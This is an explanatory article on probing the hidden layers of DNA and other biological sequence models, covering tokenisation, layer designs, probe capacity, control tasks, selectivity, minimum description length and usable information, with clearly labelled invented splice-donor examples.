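# Probing the intermediate layers of biological sequence models, and the controls that probes need

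## The sequences, the models and what a probe is

Biological sequence models are neural networks that take a stretch of DNA, RNA or protein, written as a string of letters, and compute predictions from it. Biologists use them to locate genes and regulatory elements, judge which mutations are likely to be harmful, and design new sequences. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer produces a new set of numbers for the next one. These intermediate numbers are not labelled with what they represent, and probing is a simple way to find out. A researcher trains a small classifier on the numbers from one layer to predict a known biological property, then measures how well the classifier does on sequences kept out of the training.

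The literature on probing these models centres on two questions. The first is whether short local patterns appear at a different depth from relations between distant positions. The second is whether a probe's success justifies a claim about depth, since a classifier can also succeed by memorising its training data or by using a crude difference between the classes, such as their share of G and C. DNA models are the main subject here, with protein and RNA models for comparison.

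### DNA, motifs and splice sites

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of nucleotide: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). It normally comes as two strands in which A pairs with T and C with G, so either strand determines the other. The human genome has about 3 billion of these base pairs, and about 2% of it codes for proteins, according to *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026). To use a gene, a cell transcribes it, or copies it into RNA. If the gene codes for a protein, the cell then translates the RNA into a chain of amino acids. Part of the other 98% of the genome controls which genes a cell transcribes, and how much.

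Much of that control depends on transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs, usually 6 to 20 nucleotides long. A motif is rarely one fixed sequence, so biologists traditionally describe it with a position weight matrix, a table of the probability of each nucleotide at each position. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, point out that such a table treats the positions as independent and so misses the effect of context. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas (2026), a catalogue of predicted mutation effects, includes over 2,500 recurrent sequences of this sort.

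A promoter is the stretch of DNA around the start of a gene where the transcription machinery assembles. An enhancer is a stretch, typically with several motifs, that raises the transcription of a gene from a distance. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a leukaemia mutation that replaces a single C with ACG. The mutation creates a motif for the transcription factor MYB, and expression of the gene *TAL1*, 7,500 nucleotides away, rises.

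Most copies of a motif are inactive, and proteins occupy only a fraction of them in any given cell. An exact six-letter pattern turns up by chance about once in every 4,096 positions (4 to the power 6), or some 730,000 times along one strand of the human genome. Whether a copy is active depends partly on neighbouring motifs and on how the cell has packed the DNA. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, add that the same sequence can drive different outcomes in different cell types. A probe that detects a motif has therefore detected only a sequence pattern, and showing that the model separates active copies from inactive ones takes a different experiment.

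Splicing shows why a short motif is not enough to identify a functional site. After transcription, the cell cuts stretches called introns out of the RNA and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Nearly every human intron begins with GT, at the splice donor, and ends with AG, at the splice acceptor (in RNA, U replaces T). If the four letters were equally common and independent, GT would occur at one position in 16, or about 190 million times on one strand of the human genome, but known donors number only in the hundreds of thousands. The letters around a real donor tend towards CAG before the cut and GTAAGT after it. This pattern makes donors much easier to identify but is not sufficient, because the splicing machinery also responds to the partner acceptor and to other motifs in the exon and intron.

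### Three ways to train a model

DNA language models learn from unlabelled DNA, and they come in two main kinds. A masked model, such as DNABERT or the Nucleotide Transformer, receives a sequence with part of it hidden, commonly 10 to 20% according to Veiner and Supek (2026), in *The DNA dialect*. Training adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the hidden letters. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ the visible remainder on both sides, training minimises

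$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

*D3LM* (2026) varies the hidden share during training, which makes a fixed 15% a special case.

An autoregressive model, such as HyenaDNA or Evo, predicts each letter from the ones before it and minimises $-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. Such a model can also generate DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an experiment in which Evo was given partial sequences of well-conserved microbial genes, including *rpoS* from *Escherichia coli*, to complete. What an autoregressive model computes at the G of a splice donor depends only on that G and the exon to its left, because the rest of the telltale GTAAGT comes later. A fair probe therefore has to read the model at a position further along the sequence.

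Sequence-to-function models learn from laboratory measurements instead. AlphaGenome takes 1 million base pairs and predicts 5,930 human "tracks". Each track is a row of values along the genome, such as the amount of RNA or the openness of the DNA, for one experiment in one tissue or cell type. The model also predicts contact maps, which give a value for pairs of positions that lie close together in the folded chromosome. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a successor in which the user specifies a tissue or cell state along with the DNA, and that choice changes the internal representation from the earliest layers on. The same DNA therefore has many representations, and a probe result holds for one chosen condition.

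The training objective affects what a probe can find. A model trained to predict hidden letters is rewarded for learning anything that makes those letters predictable. Nagai and colleagues argue that in regulatory DNA this is mostly background, because the letters that matter are sparse and evolution preserves the regulatory output more than the exact letters. They explain the greater success of unlabelled training on proteins by the tighter constraint on each position. This is a plausible reason to expect weaker signals for enhancers than for features such as protein structure, but it gives no reason to expect a signal at any particular layer.

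### Tokens

Before the first layer, the model cuts the sequence into units called tokens. The simplest scheme uses one token per nucleotide. Another uses runs of $k$ nucleotides, called k-mers. There are $4^k$ possible k-mers, so a model with 6-mers has 4,096 ordinary tokens. DNABERT uses overlapping k-mers, each starting one nucleotide after the previous one. Adjacent 6-mers then share five nucleotides, so a model can often fill in a hidden token by copying from its neighbours. The Nucleotide Transformer uses non-overlapping 6-mers, which shortens the input sixfold.

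The position of the cuts is arbitrary, though. The twelve letters CAGGTAAGTCCA, which contain a textbook donor, become CAGGTA and AGTCCA. With one extra A in front, the tokens are ACAGGT and AAGTCC, with a single A left over. This changes both tokens, although the donor is the same. With two extra letters in front, the G and T of the donor fall into separate tokens. Byte pair encoding, which DNABERT-2 uses, builds a vocabulary of subwords of varying length by merging the pairs of tokens that most often occur next to each other. A one-letter change can alter the surrounding tokens in this scheme too, so Veiner and Supek consider both schemes inconvenient for studying small mutations.

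Tokenisation also sets the resolution of a probe. In a single-nucleotide model a probe can target the G of a donor, but in a 6-mer model the smallest target is a block of six letters, and the probe may have to locate the donor within the block.

Farooq and colleagues, Veiner and Supek, and Avsec and colleagues describe the designs below, which cover several models common in probing work and one sequence-to-function model for comparison.

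| Model | Training | Unit of input | Longest input (base pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT | masked | overlapping k-mers | 512 |
| DNABERT-2 | masked | learned subwords | about 10,000 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | masked | non-overlapping 6-mers | about 6,000 or 12,000, by version |
| Caduceus | masked | single nucleotides | 131,000 |
| HyenaDNA | autoregressive | single nucleotides | 1 million |
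| Evo 2 | autoregressive | single nucleotides | 1 million |
| AlphaGenome | laboratory measurements | single nucleotides | 1 million |

### What a layer does

The model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token. The one-billion-parameter plant model in *A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes*, a typical case, takes 1,025 tokens, including a class token that represents the whole sequence, and turns each into a vector of 1,500 numbers. It adds a second vector to each to encode the token's position, then passes the results through 40 blocks. The last step converts the final vectors into a probability for every possible token at every position.

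The vector for position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and its length is the width of the model. In a transformer, the most common design, one layer updates it in two steps. Leaving out some normalisation, and the fact that several copies of the first step run in parallel, the update is

$$u_i = h_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_j a_{ij} V h_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = u_i + F(u_i).$$

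The first step, attention, compares a "query" vector computed from position $i$ with a "key" vector from every position $j$, and turns the results into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by a learned matrix $V$ and adds the weighted average of the results to the vector at position $i$. Only this step moves information along the sequence. The second step applies a small network $F$ to each position separately. Both steps add to the existing vector, so information from an early layer can remain many layers later unless a later step overwrites it.

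Other designs move information differently. A convolutional layer combines each position with its near neighbours, and its reach grows slowly with depth, so ten plain layers that each span five nucleotides cover only 41. HyenaDNA uses very long convolutions. Caduceus is a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary along the sequence in both directions. Evo 2 mixes convolutions with some attention. Nagai and colleagues describe how sequence-to-function models often use convolutions first to detect motifs, then attention or state-space layers to connect distant elements. The early layers of such a network cannot represent long-range relations, however it is trained. A pure transformer has no such restriction, because attention in its first layer can link the two ends of the input. If a transformer still represents local patterns in earlier layers than distant relations, that order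 comes from training rather than from the architecture.

Layers may also differ in how much of the sequence one hidden state covers. AlphaGenome shortens the sequence before its transformer layers and expands it again afterwards. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* describes each state in the middle as representing 128 base pairs. Probing for a single splice site would be a different task there than near the input or output.

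### Probes

The probe in its present form comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the features $h_k$ at each layer $k$ of an image classifier and fitted a separate linear classifier to them,

$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and the softmax function turns its scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged, and they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point they measured.

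That fall shows that information about the input becomes easier for a simple classifier to extract with depth. The amount of information cannot increase, because a layer that computes its output from the previous layer alone can lose information about the input but never add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. Everything a DNA model computes about a splice donor was already in the input sequence. The statement "the model represents donors at layer 10" is therefore shorthand for saying that a simple classifier can readily detect donors from that layer's output, so the result also depends on the kind of probe. Alain and Bengio used linear probes partly because fitting them is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck. They also thought it premature to use probes with several layers.

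Their paper also contains an early warning that a rise in probe accuracy with depth does not prove that the network has learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, when the weights were still random.

To run a layer sweep on a trained model, the researcher freezes the model, runs every labelled sequence through it once, and stores the hidden states. Storing them saves time: Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but 6,000 when they read stored features from disk. The researcher then keeps the state at one position or combines all positions into one vector, fits the same kind of probe at each layer, tunes its settings on a validation set, and scores it on a test set used for neither fitting nor tuning. In one analysis, *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta,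 Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) held out 10% of the training data for such choices. It kept those results separate from the best scores found by searching on the test set, which tend to be too high. Choosing the best of 24 layers by test score can inflate the result in the same way.

### Pooling, and probes on pairs

Pooling combines the hidden states at all positions into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate. Some researchers instead use the class token alone or, in autoregressive models, the last token. Pooling is convenient when the label belongs to the whole sequence, as in "this is a promoter", but it loses information about local properties. If one token's state changes and the others don't, the mean over 1,000 tokens changes by only a thousandth as much. At the input (layer 0), the mean of the token vectors depends only on how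 often each token occurs, so a mean-pooled probe there can classify sequences only by their token composition.

Datta and colleagues tried several kinds of pooling, including one that gives more weight to tokens with longer vectors. This weighting made almost no difference on the combined splice-site task with HyenaDNA. The probes scored 0.5240 with the plain mean and 0.5243 with the weighted mean, where 1 is perfect. The published score for HyenaDNA after further training on the task is 0.956. Datta and colleagues conclude that mean pooling alone does not explain the gap. That seems right, but each of their readouts still reduces the sequence to a single vector, and a probe placed exactly at the splice site might do considerably better.

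Long-range relations need a different set-up because each label applies to a pair of positions, such as an enhancer and the promoter it acts on, or a donor and the acceptor it pairs with. A linear probe fitted to the two concatenated hidden states fails because it gives the pair $(i,j)$ the score $w_1 \cdot h_i + w_2 \cdot h_j + b$, which adds a separate term for each member. Suppose enhancer 1 acts on promoter 1 and enhancer 2 on promoter 2, and the mismatched pairs serve as negatives. The two true pairs then have the same total score as the two false ones, so both true pairs can never score above both false ones. The probe can learn which elements are generally active, but not which belong together, unless one of the two states already contains information about the partner.

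A bilinear probe, $h_i^{\top} W h_j + b$, can express a match between two positions because it multiplies features of one by features of the other. At a width of 1,024, a full $W$ has 1,048,576 entries, but restricting it to a low rank $r$ reduces this to $2 \times 1{,}024 \times r$ numbers, or 32,768 for $r = 16$. Negative pairs also need to be chosen carefully, because true enhancer–promoter pairs tend to lie closer together than random ones, and a probe that picks up distance will appear to have found regulation.

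### A constructed example: donors and decoys

The following example and its numbers are invented. A masked DNA language model has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and one token per nucleotide. (The version of the Nucleotide Transformer in *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* has the same depth and width, but uses 6-mer tokens.) The task is to tell splice donors from decoys, which are GT pairs where no intron begins. A researcher collects 10,000 of each and takes a 400-nucleotide window around each one, with the GT always in the same position. The researcher uses 14,000 of the 20,000 windows for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing.

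The choice of decoys determines much of what the experiment tests. A probe can distinguish real sites from random GT pairs using the letters next to the GT, but it needs information from the wider context when AAGT also follows the GT in the decoys.

The researcher stores the hidden state at the G for layer 0 (the input vectors) and for each of the 24 layers. That makes 20,000 × 25 × 1,024 numbers, or about 2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping all 400 positions would take about 820 gigabytes, which is one practical reason people pool. Layer 0 also serves as a check on the set-up. Every window has a G at the same position, so the layer 0 vector there is always the same and no probe trained on it can beat chance. Anything a probe finds at a later layer comes from the surrounding letters.

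Logistic regression, the two-class version of the Alain and Bengio probe, has 1,025 parameters, one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers plus a constant. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units has 262,657: 1,024 × 256 weights and 256 constants in the hidden layer, then 256 weights and one constant at the output. With 14,000 training windows, that is almost 19 parameters per window, which gives the network ample capacity to memorise them.

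How good is a given probe? Suppose that at some layer the logistic probe flags 1,800 of the 2,000 test donors and, wrongly, 400 of the 2,000 decoys. Its accuracy is 85%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the four possible outcomes, true and false positives and negatives:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance performance, and here it is 0.70. Some papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sites that are real) and recall (the share of real sites that the probe flags). Here F1 is 0.86.

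In a real genome, decoys vastly outnumber donors. With 100 decoys to each donor and the same error rates, accuracy falls only to 80%, but the MCC falls to 0.17 because false alarms far outnumber correctly identified donors. (A classifier that always answers "decoy" would be 99% accurate.) The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen donor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen decoy, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the value does not depend on the ratio of the classes. An MCC from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance along a chromosome, and a classifier with a high AUROC can still produce a great many false alarms.

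Suppose the logistic probe's AUROC rises from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.80 at layer 2 and 0.95 at layer 10, then falls to 0.91 at layer 24, while the 256-unit network probe already reaches 0.94 at layer 2. The model may recognise donors at layer 10, and its last layers may lose some of that information as they shift to predicting letters. But the larger probe's score is also consistent with layer 2 only gathering the neighbouring letters into one vector, from which the probe computes the donor pattern. Even the logistic probe's curve might partly reflect mixing that random weights would also provide. Refitting the probes on an untrained copy of the model would test for this mixing. A control task with random labels, where only memorising helps, would show how much the larger probe can do on its own.

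## What theory and language-model experiments say about probe capacity

In the splice-donor example, the larger probe did about as well at layer 2 as the logistic probe did at layer 10. Researchers who probe models of human language have argued since 2019 about which kind of probe to trust in such a case. They most often test for part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), but the definitions that came out of the argument apply to any model with layers.

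### Information in a layer and at one position

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$ and an input sequence $X$ it is

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the input is available. With equal numbers of donors and decoys, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit.

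Let $h^{(\ell)}$ stand for the hidden states of layer $\ell$ at all positions together. In these terms, the data processing inequality reads

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;h^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;h^{(L)}).$$

Giving a probe several layers at once does not remove this limit. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) proves, for models that control robots from images and text, that a layer and any later layers together contain no more information about the target than that layer alone.

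Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended the argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If two different sentences never produce the same hidden states, then some function can recover the sentence from the states, and every "$\ge$" above becomes "$=$". Each layer then contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, whatever the model has learned. They supported the assumption by arguing that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to have exactly the same states.

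Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that autoregressive transformers with smooth activation functions and random starting weights give distinct states to distinct inputs with probability one, and that gradient descent preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two inputs with the same state. Coarse rounding of the numbers can break the result. The theorem does not cover masked models or the long convolutions of HyenaDNA, although the inequality holds for both.

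At a single position, by contrast, information about a label can grow from layer to layer, because the state $h_i^{(\ell+1)}$ depends on the states at other positions as well as on $h_i^{(\ell)}$. In the donor example, the state at the G holds 0 bits about the label at layer 0 and gains information as later layers add context. The reach of each layer limits how fast this information can grow. A masked transformer can draw on the whole window from the first layer. If the resulting state is unique to its window, it contains all of the window's information about the label after one layer, and the mutual information curve is flat from then on.

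In practice, probe performance often rises over many layers, so it must reflect how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the label rather than mutual information. For mean-pooled vectors, mutual information with the label may itself rise or fall with depth, because the mean at one layer cannot be computed from the mean at the previous layer alone.

### The case for the largest probe

A researcher who does want to estimate mutual information should use the best-performing probe available. Let $q(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the probe assigns to label $y$, and let $H_q(Y \mid h)$ be its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 q(y \mid h)$ over the data. Then

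$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h),$$

and the shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true label probabilities and those of the probe. A better probe makes the shortfall smaller, however complicated the probe is. On this view there is no difference between extracting a property from the states and learning the task, and Pimentel and colleagues rejected the advice to keep probes simple.

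Pimentel and colleagues probed a multilingual version of BERT, a masked language model, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the best validation score. For comparison, they probed fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so the estimated gain from context was 0.16 bits. In six of the other languages, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's states determine both the word and its context. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative values to the difficulty of learning the right function from finite data. Even probes chosen purely for performance had therefore partly measured ease of extraction, a notion that Pimentel and colleagues ended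 by asking the field to define properly.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A way to measure how much a probe can memorise already existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of an input layer that computes a vector for each word in isolation. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of a hand-labelled English corpus. For the control task, they drew a random tag $C(v)$ for each distinct word $v$, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and gave it to every occurrence of that word:

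$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)).$$

A control task must have two properties. *Structure* means the label depends only on the word, so a probe that learns the label of "love" from one sentence can use it in another. *Randomness* means the label of one word can't be predicted from the labels of other words, so the probe has to learn each word separately. The best possible test score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

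Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network differ by a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 21 points on random ones. The network's high score on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned, because the network does almost as well on the random tags, which ELMo cannot have learned.

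Limiting the rank of the linear probe or the number of hidden units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, but only at particular strengths. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make networks more selective. Stopping training early did little for part-of-speech probes.

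The harder task is relevant to long-range relations in DNA because both require matching two positions. Its control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which attached every occurrence of that word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on the random ones, so restricting a probe to a bilinear form does not prevent it from memorising. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative.

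The number of weights is also a poor guide to what a probe can memorise. ELMo's states have 1,024 numbers, so the full linear probe has about 46,000 weights (1,024 × 45) and the network with 10 hidden units has about 10,700. Yet the network scored 9 points higher on the random tags. The rank-10 linear probe has the same number of weights as the network, so the obvious explanation for the network's higher score is the nonlinear step between its two matrices.

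The amount of data counts as well. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a limit for two-class tasks: if the parameters of a probe can store at most $P$ bits, the probe can fit $N$ labels only so far beyond chance. For balanced random labels the argument gives

$$\text{training accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2} \cdot \frac{P}{N}}.$$

If each parameter in the donor example stores one bit, the logistic probe's 1,025 parameters can fit random labels for the 14,000 training windows with at most 66% accuracy. The limit for the network's 262,657 parameters exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The one-bit figure is arbitrary, and at eight bits per parameter the logistic probe's limit rises to 95%. A control task needs no such assumption because it measures memorisation directly.

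### When selectivity reverses a layer ranking

Earlier probing work had found that ELMo's first recurrent layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this for the linear probe's accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but found that the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to word identity being easier to read at layer 1, which is closer to the input. A probe there can combine "this word is usually a noun" with what the model has computed from context. Results on the grammatical task were less clear. The second layer again had higher selectivity with the network probe (1.4 against −1.0), but the first layer was slightly ahead with the bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2).

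Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged the assumption behind subtracting control-task accuracy, which is that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, control accuracy would not depend on the model. They tested this on GPT-2, an autoregressive language model, by repeating the control task after resetting all the model's weights to random values. Control accuracy fell with all three methods they tried, which shows that it depends on the representation too. It fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural-network probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for their own method, which has no separate probe and instead trains vectors placed in front of the sentence so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

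The objection is right, and Hewitt and Liang's account of ELMo already implies it. To solve a control task, a probe must identify the word from its hidden state, which is easier with some states than others. Comparisons between two probes on the *same* states remain valid because the representation is fixed, so the difference between 71.2 and 92.8 in the ELMo table still comes from the probes.

Comparisons between layers are less reliable. Layer 2 has a 5.4-point advantage in selectivity because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the control task but only 0.6 points lower on the real task. The advantage comes entirely from words being harder to identify. A layer could raise its selectivity by discarding word identity without gaining any information about parts of speech. A layer sweep should therefore show the real and control curves separately, since readers can't tell from the difference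 alone which curve changed.

The two papers also report different results for untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang found random tags easier to learn from an untrained version of ELMo (75.7% for the linear probe) than from the trained one. The contrast with GPT-2 is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. Li and colleagues also trained their probes for a single pass through the data. The definition of "untrained" also matters when such networks serve as baselines for DNA models.

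### Choosing the control

Pimentel and colleagues also objected that choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at lookup, although knowing individual words is part of knowing a language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task as well as anything can. Lookup is legitimate if the purpose is to tag words, but a probe that does the lookup itself reveals little about what the model computed from context.

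The objection does apply when the property is itself close to a lookup. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for two properties of each word: its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its grammatical ending, such as past tense or plural. A linear probe recovered the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but selectivity stayed close to zero. For endings, accuracy was mostly above 90% and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 (the maximum is 1). Dictionary form follows almost entirely from the word itself, so a control task that also rewards identifying the word is about as easy, and near-zero selectivity here does not show that the information is missing. A DNA counterpart would be the amino acid that a codon (three nucleotides) specifies, which a probe can look up from the letters.

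*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar case. When the task was to name an object's colour, network probes scored almost the same on real and control labels in all six models tested. But in several of those models, the correct colour could be read by applying the model's own output matrix to a hidden state.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts random-label controls to a different shortcut, the position of a state in the chain. It uses probes to predict which intermediate states of a language model will correct a failed answer when copied into another run. Early states do so more often, so a probe could score well using position alone, and a control task with one label per word would miss this. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the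 states at each position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

A control can also fail to test memorisation at all. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and tests the probes on questions that were not in the training set. Memorised answers cannot help with new questions, so the control score should stay near the 25% of random guessing for a probe of any size, and selectivity reduces to accuracy minus chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explicitly distinguishes tasks where memorising helps from tasks where it does not. In its classification tasks, the training and test data share words, so a control probe can score well by memorising each word's random label. In its regression tasks, probes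 predict statistics of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), and no n-gram occurs in both sets, so memorising does not help. Long DNA windows rarely recur either, so a control task for nucleotides needs to assign its random labels to a smaller unit that does recur.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also reflects the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the states, and the sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. If both share a probe that gives probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident, correct predictions need few bits. But the receiver does not start with the trained probe, so the code length must also account for the probe.

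The *variational code* pays openly. It treats the weights $\theta$ of the probe as uncertain, with a learned distribution $\beta$ and a prior distribution $\alpha$ that both parties agree on in advance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\right].$$

The first term is the description length of the probe, and the second is the description length of the labels. A probe that needs precise values for many weights has a long description.

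The *online code* never transmits the probe. The sender divides the data into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and sends the labels of the first block without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both parties then train the same probe on what they have and use it for the next block, retraining after each one:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}\!\left(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid h_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\right).$$

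In an invented illustration, the 14,000 training windows of the donor example are split into blocks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The first block takes 1,000 bits at any layer. The probe at layer 10 then takes 0.4 bits per label for the second block and 0.3 for the third, a total of 1,000 + 1,200 + 3,000 = 5,200 bits. The probe at layer 2 takes 0.9 bits per label for the second block and 0.3 for the third, a total of 1,000 + 2,700 + 3,000 = 6,700 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the code for layer 2 is longer because its probe needed more examples to get there.

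Voita and Titov applied the online and variational codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The lengths were 515 kilobits for random tags and 96 for real ones at layer 1, and 717 and 115 at layer 2. The variational code was also longer for the random tags, and it removed units that the probe did not need. At layer 1 it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and of 272 and 260 for the random ones.

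Code length depends much less than accuracy on the probe's settings. At the input layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in 8 of the 10 settings tried, whereas code length separated them correctly in all 10. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, with differences of at most 0.2 points, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

The online code's length still depends partly on the probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code has no explicit penalty for complexity and depends on the learning algorithm. Voita and Titov had interpreted the code's excess over the final probe's cross-entropy as the length of the probe's description. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the excess is an upper bound on the description length of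 the trained parameters, measured relative to what the chosen algorithm tends to produce. A different optimiser or starting point may therefore change the code's length. A short code also does not show that the model computed anything from context, because a probe can shorten the code by using word identity or, in DNA, base composition.

### Usable information

Mutual information ignores the cost of extraction, and description length measures that cost in bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead built the restriction into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

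$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over members of the family that receive no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

The family must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that the result is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text, but which a reader with limited computing power can use only after decryption.

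A small genomic example, also invented, shows how a layer can do the same. Let the label be 1 when exactly one of two motifs is present, and let each motif occur independently in half of the sequences. Suppose that one layer has a coordinate for each motif. The two coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information for linear probes is 0 bits, because the coordinates of the two motif combinations with label 1 add up to the same values as those of the two with label 0. If the next layer computes "one but not both" and stores it in a separate coordinate, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the layer has added no Shannon information. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the combination itself, so for that probe the usable information would be 1 bit at both layers.

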